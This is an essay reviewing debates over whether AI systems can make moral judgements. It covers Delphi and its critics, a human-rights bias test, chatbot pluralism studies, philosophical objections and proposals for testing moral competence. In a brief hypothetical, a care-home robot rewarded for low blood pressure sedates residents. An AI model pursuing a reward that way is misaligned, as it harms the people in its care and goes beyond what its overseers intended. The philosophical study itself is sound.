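Delphi's builders presented the diversity of their annotators' judgements as an advantage. Talat and colleagues reply that this diversity is useful for describing opinions but harmful for deriving a norm, because a norm that included everybody's judgements would contradict itself.

Majority voting doesn't remove the problem, even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose that three people judge three statements:

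| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cara | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is always wrong | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hiding a surprise party from a friend involves lying | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hiding a surprise party from a friend is always wrong | yes | no | no | no |

The majority accepts the first two statements but rejects the third, which follows from them, so its answers are inconsistent even though each person's answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A model trained to reproduce the majority's answer to each statement would also reproduce the contradiction.

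Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi a questionnaire about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good. Delphi always agreed with statements that everyone's welfare counts equally, and never agreed that harming someone for the greater good is acceptable. Many people hold both opinions, and the two are consistent. The questionnaire has only nine statements, so it's weak evidence, but it suggests that pooled judgements aren't always incoherent.

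### What short texts leave out, and what the labels mix together

Talat and colleagues also doubt that the annotators judged the act the user is asking about, which the argument so far has assumed. An annotator who reads "stealing money if you are bored" doesn't know who is stealing, from whom, or how much. Some descriptions are also ambiguous. Delphi's builders had it compare "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" with "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger", but the first phrase could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it. There is also no list of all possible moral situations from which to draw a representative sample.

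The form of the question can also affect the answer. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment by Kathryn Francis and colleagues, in which people chose different solutions to moral dilemmas when they read about them than when they had to act in virtual reality. If the same person judges an act differently on paper and when facing it, a dataset of written judgements records only the response on paper, which isn't obviously the better one.

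Ambiguity and missing context are much less serious problems for current chatbots, because a user can describe a situation over several pages and the chatbot can ask questions before it answers. But the chatbot still has only the user's account, and people in a quarrel tend to leave out the other person's side.

Another complaint is that many of Delphi's verdicts aren't about morality. Its output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is true in the sense that the milk might make the drinker ill. It gave "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant, which is health advice, and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which presumably reflects a religious rule. The builders' own examples also include a legal rule, "you are not allowed to smoke on a flight". The word "should" is itself ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" might be a question about what the student wants,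 what would help the student's plans, or what the rules require, and Talat and colleagues count only the last as possibly ethical.

Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing recent work in moral psychology, according to which there is no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. That may justify putting rudeness and cruelty in one dataset, but it doesn't justify including allergies. Different kinds of "shouldn't" rest on different evidence. A doctor can correct the advice about coffee in pregnancy (health services generally recommend limiting it rather than avoiding it), while the advice to the Mormon depends on whether she accepts her church's authority. Someone who reads only "you shouldn't" can't tell which kind of reason to look for.

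There is some evidence that newer models also process these categories together. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of 14 models, located attention heads (components that pass information between words) involved in moral choices. Removing them weakened the models' preference for the better of two options by a median of 24% for pairs the study classes as moral and 21% for those it classes as normative, compared with 5% and 7% for randomly chosen heads. The heads also accounted for only about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive pairs about a person, so they don't seem to be specialised in morality. However, the results varied a lot between models, and in most of them at least one random set of heads mattered as much for the moral pairs.

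### The human-rights test

A test by Delphi's own builders shows how hard it is to keep description and prescription apart. Jiang and colleagues wrote 38 templates based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "… have the right to own property", and filled each with 213 identities, such as "poor people" or "women", to produce 8,094 statements. They assumed that everyone should have all of these rights, and counted each statement Delphi failed to affirm as evidence of bias.

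Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it failed on 0.2%, or about 15. The table shows Jiang and colleagues' error rates for some of the groups. Delphi+ is the version they retrained on crowdworkers' corrections.

| Identities | Delphi, "have the right" | Delphi, "should have the right" | Delphi+, "have the right" |
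|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.30% | 0.19% | 0.68% |
| Socio-economic status | 6.07% | 1.21% | 2.02% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 0% | 2.30% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 0.16% | 1.10% |
| Nationality | 0.97% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Gender | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jiang and colleagues think that the wording "have the right" led Delphi to reflect the world as it is, while "should have the right" led it to reflect the world as people would like it to be. This is plausible for some of the errors. People in North Korea lack many of these rights in practice, so denying that they "have" them could be an accurate description. It's less plausible for the error about poor people owning property, since they can legally do so in most countries. Delphi also made errors about wealthy people and beautiful people, which look more like confusion over unusual phrases than descriptions of injustice.

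A simpler explanation is that Delphi tended to agree with sentences containing "should have the right". One could test this by adding "should" to sentences about rights nobody has, such as a right to other people's wages, and seeing whether agreement rises there too.

Delphi was trained to predict whether society in general would agree with a statement, but its builders used the declaration as the answer key when scoring it. A sentence such as "Poor people have the right to own property" could be a claim about law and practice, or a moral claim that holds even where the law denies the right. The declaration uses such sentences in the moral sense, so the builders held a model of opinion to a moral standard. They openly acknowledge this, and point out that the standard excludes the opinions of people who support slavery.

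Even if Delphi had made no errors with "should", it would still have been predicting that people agree with the statement "poor people should have the right to own property". Their agreement is a fact about people, and the word "should" in the statement doesn't make the prediction a reason to believe the statement.

### Whether the replies close the gap

The builders mainly reply that they only describe moral opinions. The public website warned people not to use the outputs as advice, and Jiang and colleagues say that they do not endorse using Delphi to make decisions for people. If every reader took "it's wrong" as short for "most US crowdworkers would call this wrong", there would be no prescription to justify. However, Jiang and colleagues recognise that readers tend to assume generated text is meant to communicate something, and that people might treat such a system as an authority. Since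 the output itself would be easy to change, a warning on a website is a weak remedy.

The disclaimer is even less effective when no person reads the verdict. A team that included some of Delphi's builders used the system to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. Because the verdict affects what the agent does, whoever connects the two systems is relying on a norm, roughly "the agent should avoid what these people would call wrong". That norm is sensible for a game, but the developer has to supply and defend it because it isn't in the training data.

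Correcting the model with principles is a better reply, because it adds the missing kind of premise. If everyone has an equal right to own property, then a model that denies this right to homeless people is wrong, however many annotators agree with it. The justification comes from the principle and the arguments for it, and the recorded opinions help only with applying it. This works where a principle clearly covers the case. The declaration of human rights does not cover whether to skip a brother's wedding, and in cases like that the corrected system still relies on the 60–40 split.

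Defenders can also point out that people learn morality from other people's opinions. A small child learns that hitting is wrong largely because adults say so, and nobody concludes that she can never know it. This answers the crudest form of the objection, that nothing learnt from opinions can count as moral knowledge.

A child learning right from wrong is told what others judge to be right or wrong, but she also sees her brother cry, hears adults' reasons, and may later decide that some of what they taught her was wrong. Delphi's training data, which pairs situations with judgements, contains hardly any of this. A person who had only memorised the neighbours' verdicts, and never asked whether they were right, would be in much the same position as Delphi. Critics can accept this comparison, since few people would treat that person's verdicts as authoritative either.

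The reply is a stronger defence of language models than of fine-tuning on labels. Before fine-tuning, a model trains on text that includes arguments for and against majority opinions, including abolitionist pamphlets. The claim that it can only mimic the people polled is therefore too strong for a model that draws on this material as well as the annotators' labels. Even so, the training doesn't reward the model for preferring the better argument unless someone has judged which argument is better.

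### Chatbots trained on principles and ratings

Chatbot developers commonly have people rate possible responses, then train the model to produce the kind that gets high ratings. The objection applies almost unchanged to this part of the training. Raters' preference for an answer doesn't show that it is right, and they may have preferred it for being clear or polite.

The objection applies differently when a model is trained on written principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains claims about what is good, so a verdict that follows from it does not derive an "ought" from a survey of opinions. But the fact that a company wrote down a principle still shows only what some people think. The verdict is only as well justified as the principle and the model's application of it, and training the model to follow a document cannot show that the document is right.

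A published document does answer part of the complaint about debate, because anyone can quote a sentence from it and explain what is wrong. This is hardly possible with 1.7 million labels. Talat and colleagues ask for this kind of transparency. They also ask for participation, which a published document improves less, because critics can publish objections but the company decides whether to change the text.

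It's also doubtful that a chatbot's verdicts describe people's opinions. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared ten chatbot models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They had the dilemmas rewritten and dropped those that a model still recognised as coming from the forum. They put each dilemma to each model once for every human judgement it had received, 32 on average, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from people.

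When people largely agreed, the models matched them well. When people were almost evenly divided, the share of "acceptable" answers from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. With 32 answers on each side, chance alone would produce a difference of about 10 points. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". These models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

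Giving answers that vary less than people's would be a serious failure in a system that claims to describe opinion. It matters less in one that is supposed to give considered advice, since a sensible friend who hears the same story 32 times should probably give the same answer each time. But then both the friend and the chatbot need a reason for the answer other than what most people think. The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values.

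Russo and colleagues improved the match by 64.3% by prompting the models with sets of values that people tend to bring up on the topic. This could help someone who wants to hear the range of views before deciding about the wedding, but she could not learn from it which of those views to accept.

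## The objection that there is no one there to judge

Even if a chatbot always gave the woman good advice about her brother's wedding, critics could still raise the ontological objection and deny that it had judged anything. They disagree about which requirement it fails to meet, such as being able to question its own aims, being able to feel, acting for reasons, or having free will. Some of these requirements would exclude any machine that computer scientists know how to build, while others would exclude only the kinds they have built so far.

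### Questioning one's own aims

In chess, if both players want to win, a good move is just one that makes winning more likely, so working out the odds settles which moves are good. Sparks argues that moral words work differently. An act may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" doesn't mean "keeps a promise", since it is sometimes right to break one. Nor does it mean "produces the most happiness". Even if producing the most happiness is always right, someone who treated every moral question as a question about total happiness, and couldn't wonder whether producing the most happiness was right, would not be making moral judgements in Sparks's sense.

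Sparks also thinks that a moral judgement combines two things that philosophers usually keep apart. If someone believes there is milk in the fridge and there is none, her belief is mistaken and she should change it. If she wants there to be milk and there is none, her desire isn't mistaken, and she may go out and buy some. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. (They usually say that beliefs have a mind-to-world direction and desires a world-to-mind direction, but Sparks swaps the labels.) According to the Humean theory of motivation, no single state can have both directions. Yet the judgement that it would be wrong to skip the wedding seems to have both. The woman is trying to get the answer right, as with a belief, and if she decides that skipping it would be wrong, she will normally feel some motivation to go.

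Because of this double character, a person can look at what she wants, ask whether it would be good to act on it, and change course because of the answer. Sparks's argument against present designs is roughly this:

1. To make a moral judgement, one has to use "good" or "right" in a sense that no description exhausts.
2. One also has to be able to ask whether one's own aims are good in that sense, and the answer has to be able to affect what one does.
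3. Systems that only predict people's verdicts, or only maximise a reward, can't do this.
4. So these systems don't make moral judgements.

The case against predictors is that they predict people's verdicts without assessing whether those verdicts are right.

Reinforcement learning looks more promising, because the reward steers the system without being up to the system, rather as a moral standard is supposed to steer a person. The system takes an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$, receives a numerical reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and learns to choose actions that maximise the expected total

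$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose designers reward a care-home robot for keeping the residents' blood pressure low, and it discovers that sedatives work well. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the question of whether low blood pressure is worth having at that price. Many such systems also learn a value function, which estimates future reward. It is a bit like a belief, because it can be accurate or inaccurate, and a bit like a desire, because it guides action. But it only estimates how much reward will come, and can't show whether the reward is worth pursuing.

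The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. For example, a system that runs a farm might not know whether people want cheap eggs or contented hens. In this invented example, caging the hens is worth 10 if people want cheap eggs and −20 if they want contented hens, while a roomy barn is worth 2 and 10. When both possibilities are equally likely, the barn has the higher expected value (6 against −5). As the system observes shoppers choosing the cheapest eggs, the probability that people want cheap eggs rises, and once it passes about 0.79 the system cages the hens, because its only uncertainty was about what people want. Sparks thinks that people today do collectively prefer to treat animals horribly, and that a machine able to judge could assess whether this is right even when it was certain of the preference.

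Sparks suggests that a machine might need some permanent uncertainty about its goal, but leaves open whether probabilities could express it. Another difficulty is that most reinforcement learners treat a chess move as a single action, even though the same move can be a blunder, a kindness to a child or an attempt to hustle an opponent. Sparks presents these as design problems that researchers may yet solve.

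The claim that a predictor can't question its aims is less secure for chatbots than for Delphi. A chatbot can discuss whether maximising happiness is right, and can criticise its developer's guidelines if asked. A critic may say that it is only continuing text as people would, because its training rewarded that. But the training objective doesn't settle what the trained system can do. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet people still ask whether they ought to have children, and some decide not to. To show that a particular model can't question its aims, a critic needs evidence about that model. Equally, a model that prints "but would it be right?" gives little evidence of moral judgement if the answer never changes what it does next.

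### The amoralist

Sparks and the motivational internalists both connect judging with being moved to act. The usual counterexample is the *amoralist*, a person who makes moral judgements but isn't moved by them. Suppose a man is about to cheat his sister out of an inheritance. He agrees that this is wrong, explains why, wins an argument with a friend who thinks it is fine, and then does it without any reluctance. If he sincerely judges that cheating her is wrong, then judging doesn't require motivation, and a machine without motives might still judge.

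Internalists usually answer that the amoralist doesn't really judge the act wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that people like him use moral words as if in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means roughly "what people call wrong". Critics describe Delphi's verdicts in much the same way. The philosopher Michael Smith compares the amoralist with someone blind from birth who has learnt to apply colour words correctly using a device. People disagree about whether she has fully mastered the word "red", and they have conflicting intuitions about the amoralist too.

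Psychopaths are the nearest real case. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that they can report what other people think is right or wrong but have no moral convictions of their own, and that they aren't full moral agents. The evidence is disputed. Some findings suggest that psychopaths can't appreciate moral reasons, but others are equally consistent with the view that they recognise what is wrong and aren't moved by it. So the evidence on psychopaths doesn't settle whether the man with the inheritance is possible.

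The amoralist is a good reason to doubt that every moral judgement comes with motivation, but he offers only limited support to defenders of machine judgement. He still believes that cheating his sister is wrong, so they would have to show that a model has such beliefs, which is a separate dispute. He also presumably learnt the word "wrong" among people who care about wrongdoing. Some internalists accept individual amoralists for this reason, but deny that a community could be making moral judgements if none of its members had ever been moved by them. A language model is hard to classify on this view, because it learnt its moral words from people who cared, but may never have cared about anything itself.

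### Whether judging takes feeling

Véliz thinks that the missing ingredient is *sentience*, which she defines as the capacity, at a minimum, to experience pleasure and pain. Her argument is about moral agency:

1. A moral agent has to be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values something can act for moral reasons.
3. A being that can't feel can't value anything.
4. Algorithms can't feel.
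5. So algorithms aren't moral agents.

The argument also applies to verdicts, because Véliz thinks that one can't understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain.

Véliz illustrates this with an imaginary creature, the *moral zombie*, which behaves exactly as people do but has no experiences. It gives to charity, protects the vulnerable, and sometimes betrays its friends, but it feels no joy when it saves a life and no guilt when it takes one. Suppose the zombie is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that a creature that has never felt pain is responding to the reason the woman gave. Similarly, she thinks that when a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction.

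Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, objects that zombie cases beg the question. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. If you told a believer in phlogiston that only one of two fireplaces contained any, they would feel sure that only that one could hold a fire, but this feeling would not be evidence for phlogiston. Similarly, the intuition that zombies can't be moral agents may just express the theory that moral agents must be conscious. The objection is fair against a bare appeal to zombies, but less so against the example of the foot, which gives a separate reason to think that feeling matters.

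The example works best for wrongs that consist in causing pain. Reading a partner's messages may be wrong even if the partner never finds out or suffers. A being without feelings could perhaps see that it is unfair to pay two people differently for the same work. Véliz could answer that such a being wouldn't care about the unfairness, but an amoralist doesn't care either. Her view of motivation comes from Hume, who thought beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Kantians reject this because they think moral demands apply to every rational being, whatever it feels.

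Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. Chatbots now routinely change an answer when a user gives them a reason, and they refuse some requests on moral grounds. Véliz could reply that the reason is just another input, but then the difference between a chatbot and a person would be that the person feels, and no longer that only the person's answers can be changed by argument.

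Functionalists about morality think that being a moral agent is just functioning as one. Véliz replies first that machines may never function as people do, because they follow proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wanted a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but eventually a case would come up that no exception covered. Her second reply, which she considers more important, is that if people treat machines as moral agents, the humans who built and deployed them will escape blame. Both replies are reasons for caution, but neither shows that a machine that did function as people do would fail to judge.

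### Whether anyone could check

Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing. She adds that she can't prove it of rocks either, and puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms feel.

Some philosophers turn this difficulty into an argument against requiring consciousness at all. People recognise one another as moral agents every day, they argue, without being able to check anyone's inner experience, so inner experience can't be one of the conditions. Gudmunsen thinks that this version fails, because people do have good grounds to believe that other humans are conscious. Other humans have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, and the idea that only one person is conscious explains the world badly. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the argument to non-humans:

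1. People don't know whether non-humans are conscious.
2. If so, they can't take account of consciousness when deciding which non-humans are moral agents.
3. If they can't take account of it, it isn't a condition of moral agency for non-humans.

One reply is that something can be a condition even if nobody can detect it. Water would still be H₂O if nobody could test for it. Gudmunsen answers with an imaginary planet where half of the watery liquid is H₂O, half is another compound, XYZ, and nobody can tell them apart. The people there call both liquids "water". It would be strange to say that they are wrong half the time, because their word covers both.

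That is a good answer where nobody can ever detect the difference, but it fits the restricted argument badly, because Gudmunsen has granted that people can know other humans are conscious. A better comparison is murder, which requires intent. Archaeologists who find a Bronze Age skeleton with a fractured skull may never learn whether anyone meant to kill. They conclude that they don't know whether it was murder, not that murder didn't require intent in the Bronze Age. Gudmunsen thinks that a condition which people can check only in humans is unjustifiably human-centred, and that a theory of moral agency should explain non-humans too. But for some non-humans, the correct answer may be that nobody knows.

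Even so, the difficulty weakens Véliz's conclusion. She can say there is no good evidence that any machine judges, but she can't claim to know that none does. There may not even be a fact to know. Gudmunsen describes an argument by the philosophers David Papineau and Peter Carruthers that human consciousness accompanies both certain functions and certain kinds of brain tissue, and that nothing settles which of the two the word "conscious" refers to. It would then be indeterminate whether a machine with the functions but not the tissue was conscious, and so whether it met Véliz's condition.

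### Rules and reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections to weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They wanted objections that would still apply however good the technology became. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out one of them like this:

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
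2. Moral judgement isn't codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons can't exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues mostly defend the claim that moral judgement can't be codified. They draw on John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would strike people as wrong in some cases. But their other premise, that a machine would need someone to write the principles down, is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine that learns from examples doesn't need this, and neither would one that copied the workings of a human brain.

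A defender might reply that a trained network still follows rules, because every step is arithmetic. This changes what "codifiable" means. McDowell's argument is about principles that a person could state and apply, and machines don't need moral judgement to be codifiable in that sense. Neither McDowell nor anyone else has shown that no calculation could reproduce good judgement. Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it creates jobs, which shows that learning from examples can go badly wrong, but that is a fault in one system.

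The other objection is about motives. Purves and colleagues ask readers to imagine a racist who joins an army because he longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who only ever kills legitimate targets. Many people would think it wrong to send him, even though he kills nobody whom a better soldier would have spared. An autonomous weapon has no hatred, but according to Purves and colleagues it has no good reasons either, so it resembles a sociopath who shoots accurately and feels nothing. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

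1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one needs a belief and a desire, or at least has to take some consideration as counting in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting machines decide to kill.

They accept that other considerations can outweigh this objection. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier, who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, with a machine that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It would be hard to defend sending the soldier just because his reasons are better. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) also argues that a weapon incapable of acting for wrong reasons is preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably,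 but not certainly, act for the right ones. Both replies are about which to deploy, and leave open whether a machine can act for reasons.

Functionalists think that a machine can act for reasons. Gudmunsen compares machines with groups such as companies. People say that a company believes its market is shrinking and wants to sell a factory, and many philosophers accept this as literally true because the company's internal states function as beliefs and desires do in a person. Similarly, if a hospital's software withholds penicillin because its records show that the patient is allergic, and would have given the drug otherwise, then on a functionalist account the allergy was its reason. For this to be a moral reason, the software would presumably also have to treat harm to patients as counting against an action in many other situations, including unfamiliar ones. Purves and colleagues would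 say that the software still isn't taking anything as a reason. But if functionalists are right, whether a machine acts for moral reasons depends on how that particular machine works.

### Kantian alignment without a Kantian agent

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts that machines aren't moral agents and argues that this matters less than critics suppose:

1. A moral agent in Kant's sense has free will and gives the moral law to itself.
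2. AI systems act on rules and goals that come from their programming and training data.
3. So AI systems aren't moral agents in Kant's sense.
4. But something can act as a moral principle requires without being a moral agent.
5. So developers can still align AI systems with Kant's principle.

The first half of the argument is weaker than it looks. A person's principles also come from outside, through genes, parents and schooling. Kant held that people are free even though everything they observably do has causes, so pointing out the causes of a machine's behaviour doesn't prove that it is unfree.

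To support the second half, Sanwoolu describes a child who always tells the truth because her parents forbid lying. She does what honesty requires, although she doesn't yet understand why it matters. Kant's formula of universal law requires people to act only on a *maxim* (roughly, a personal policy) that they could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a false promise fails this test, because if everybody made such promises, nobody would believe them. Sanwoolu thinks that an AI system can simulate the test without acting from duty. Other philosophers, including Purves and Jenkins in a later paper with Brian Talbot, reply that only moral agents have duties. Sanwoolu answers that developers can constrain a machine by a moral principle without holding the machine accountable to it.

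The test only works if the machine starts with a sensible maxim. Jonathan Dancy, who doubts that morality consists of principles, gives an example in which causing someone pain is wrong, causing it as a lawful punishment isn't, and doing so for a crime the person didn't commit is wrong again. You can't tell from the formula which of these facts belong in the maxim. Sanwoolu answers that people use practical judgement to revise their maxims as they notice relevant facts. Someone who promised under duress to pay Toby $5,000 can replace "keep your promises" with a maxim that makes an exception for coerced promises.

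Sanwoolu thinks transformers, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots, have a functional equivalent of this judgement because they weigh each word against its context. They can tell "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". The analogy is weak, because working out what a word means is very different from noticing that coercion cancels a promise. Chatbots can often notice that too, but the evidence for it comes from their answers, not from the way they process words.

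Sanwoolu also tried the idea on Google's Gemini in 2024, with a story about a man called Harry who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini gave Harry's maxim as using the oven "even though it wastes energy and resources", and rejected this as a universal law. Asked for other possible maxims, it suggested that Harry was using the oven because he couldn't afford a better one, which it rated as a maxim that could pass or fail, or that he was using it just this once while working towards something more sustainable, which it rated as likely to pass. Sanwoolu sees some sensitivity to context in this, but notes that Gemini's reasoning was about the consequences of everyone using such ovens, whereas Kant would look for a contradiction in what Harry wills. The baking was also the same each time and only the maxim changed, so a system that can choose the maxim can make many acts pass. Human Kantians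 face this difficulty too, but they can at least ask what Harry's maxim really was, and it is unclear what would count as a machine's real maxim for its own actions.

### Judging and being responsible

Véliz equates being a moral agent with being responsible for one's moral actions. This makes it easy to assume that a machine can't judge because nobody can hold it responsible. But a seven-year-old can see that leaving a classmate out of a game was mean, and why, though few adults would hold her fully responsible for what she does. If she can make a moral judgement, then judging doesn't require full responsibility.

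Formosa and Ryan use a classification by the philosopher James Moor that allows for this gap. *Explicit ethical agents* represent ethical considerations and act on them. *Full ethical agents* also have consciousness, intentionality (roughly, states that are about something) and free will. Formosa and Ryan therefore say their crude self-driving car, which swerves towards the smaller number of pedestrians, makes "an explicit utilitarian judgment". Véliz thinks the two categories are one, because nothing can respond adequately to ethical problems without feeling. Sparks would also deny that the car judges, but on the grounds that it can't ask whether saving the larger number is right. Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "judgement", but the car clearly lacks people's ability to ask that question.

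Gudmunsen argues that a machine could respond to moral reasons by relying on other people's moral views, without being responsible for the result. Gudmunsen also thinks that designed systems generally aren't autonomous enough to be responsible, though some kinds of design might avoid this problem. Gudmunsen considers artificial evolution the most promising way to produce a moral agent.

Véliz argues that punishing a robot, for example by locking it in a cell, would be only for show, because a robot that values nothing loses nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should nevertheless be able to interpret and respond to human blame, since they will certainly make mistakes. A robot that improves when people blame it doesn't thereby deserve the blame, though building it that way may be sensible engineering. Robert Sparrow's point that machines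 can't feel remorse likewise bears mainly on whether they can have moral authority. Véliz also fears that developers will escape blame, but a company can be answerable for its employees' decisions even though the employees make judgements, so developers could be answerable for a machine whether or not it judges.

### Every machine, or only certain designs

The arguments differ a lot in how much they would exclude if they were sound:

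| Argument | What it excludes | What could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one's aims (Sparks) | Systems that only predict verdicts or maximise a reward | A machine that can question its aims and act on the answer |
| Codifiability (Purves and colleagues) | Machines that apply a written list of principles | Learning from examples, or copying a brain |
| Sentience (Véliz) | Every machine that can't feel | A machine that can feel, which may need a body |
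| Right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | Every machine without attitudes such as belief and desire | The right internal organisation, if functionalists are correct |
| Kantian freedom (Sanwoolu) | Every machine whose principles come from its programming and data | Possibly an evolved machine, if Gudmunsen is right about autonomy |

The codifiability argument excludes only one way of building machines, although Purves and colleagues offered it as an objection to every possible machine. Sparks's argument excludes more designs, including some very capable ones, and leaves researchers with a problem to work on.

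The other three come closer to ruling out machines altogether, though none quite does. Véliz allows that robots might one day have desires and values of their own, but thinks this would be because they could feel, not because they could compute more. Purves and colleagues concede that a machine might conceivably reproduce human moral judgement. These two arguments and the Kantian one are therefore better understood as objections to a whole line of development. If Véliz is right, a chatbot could improve until it gave better advice about the wedding than any friend, and still be no closer to making a moral judgement.

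## The view that competence is what counts, and how it is tested

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the useful question about any system that gives verdicts is whether it responds reliably to moral considerations, and they don't wait for an answer about its inner life. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to skip her brother's wedding may care less about whether it judges anything in Véliz's sense than about whether its advice depends on the right things. The advice should probably change if she adds that her ex-husband used to hit her, and it should stay the same if she only tells the story in a different order.

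### Performance and competence

They call this ability *moral competence*: reaching fitting verdicts because of the morally relevant features of a case, and not by accident or imitation. In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a plan for testing it in the journal Nature. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained their main distinction to his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). A system shows moral *performance* if its outputs are morally appropriate, but it shows competence only if those outputs are based on morally relevant considerations.

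The same distinction applies in arithmetic. A pupil who has memorised the answers to last year's paper gets full marks on it but fails when the teacher changes the numbers. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that a system which perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They think Delphi was in the same position on moral questions.

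Haas and colleagues care about competence mainly because nobody can test a model on every case in advance. A hospital that wanted a model's help in allocating organs could check the model's verdicts on a few hundred past cases, but the next case will differ from all of them. Correct verdicts on the past cases give some reason to expect a good verdict on the new one if the model reached them by taking account of need, urgency and the chance of success, but much less if it was right because the cases resembled textbook examples.

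Testing for competence partly answers the epistemological objection. Critics complain that the usual tests compare a system's verdicts with people's verdicts, which may be wrong. A competence test doesn't need a list of correct verdicts, because it checks what the system's verdicts depend on. Researchers still need some moral premises to decide which features are relevant, but the premise that the day of the week makes no difference to whether a lie is wrong is much easier to accept than a verdict on a hard case.

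Competence is a less promising answer to the ontological objection. A functionalist might say that a system with enough competence is making judgements, and Véliz would say that it isn't unless it can feel. People who study competence can work together without settling this disagreement.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, divides competence into an analytical part, which is recognising and understanding reasons, and a practical part, which is being disposed to act on them. A person can have the first without the second, since she may know exactly what she ought to do and not do it. Nearly all the tests below measure the analytical part.

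### The facsimile problem

May told UAB Reporter that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the New York Times column The Ethicist. He doesn't think this shows expertise. Imitated moral reasoning can look just like the real thing, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. Models have trained on most of the internet, including the standard moral puzzles and what philosophers have written about them, so a good answer to a well-known puzzle may paraphrase somebody else's.

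They therefore want both adversarial tests, designed to make a model fail if it is merely imitating, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive signs of competence. An adversarial question should be new but resemble a familiar pattern that suggests the wrong answer. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother.

Two cases in *Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, show how such a test could work. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, his father agrees to help, but insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to keep it secret. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. In both, the child is the husband's half-sibling. A model that had only learnt to link words like "father", "son's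 wife" and "child" with incest would condemn both versions, even though the clinic version involves no deception or sex. People may also have doubts about the clinic version, but their reasons should be different.

A single question can also have many morally relevant features, which Haas and colleagues call *moral multidimensionality*. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but usually not when you are planning her surprise party. They suggest building questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, so researchers can swap one part at a time and see which swaps change the model's verdict.

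Tests should also vary the wording and format of questions, because models have been brittle in ways people usually aren't. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold. Haas and colleagues mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

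The last difficulty they describe is that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life. Clever question design can't remove this difficulty, and they think developing tests suited to particular cultures may take a global effort. If a test counted only one tradition's considerations as relevant, a model would lose marks for reasoning well in another tradition.

### What most tests leave out

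*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral abilities. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often from crowdworkers. Only 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information.

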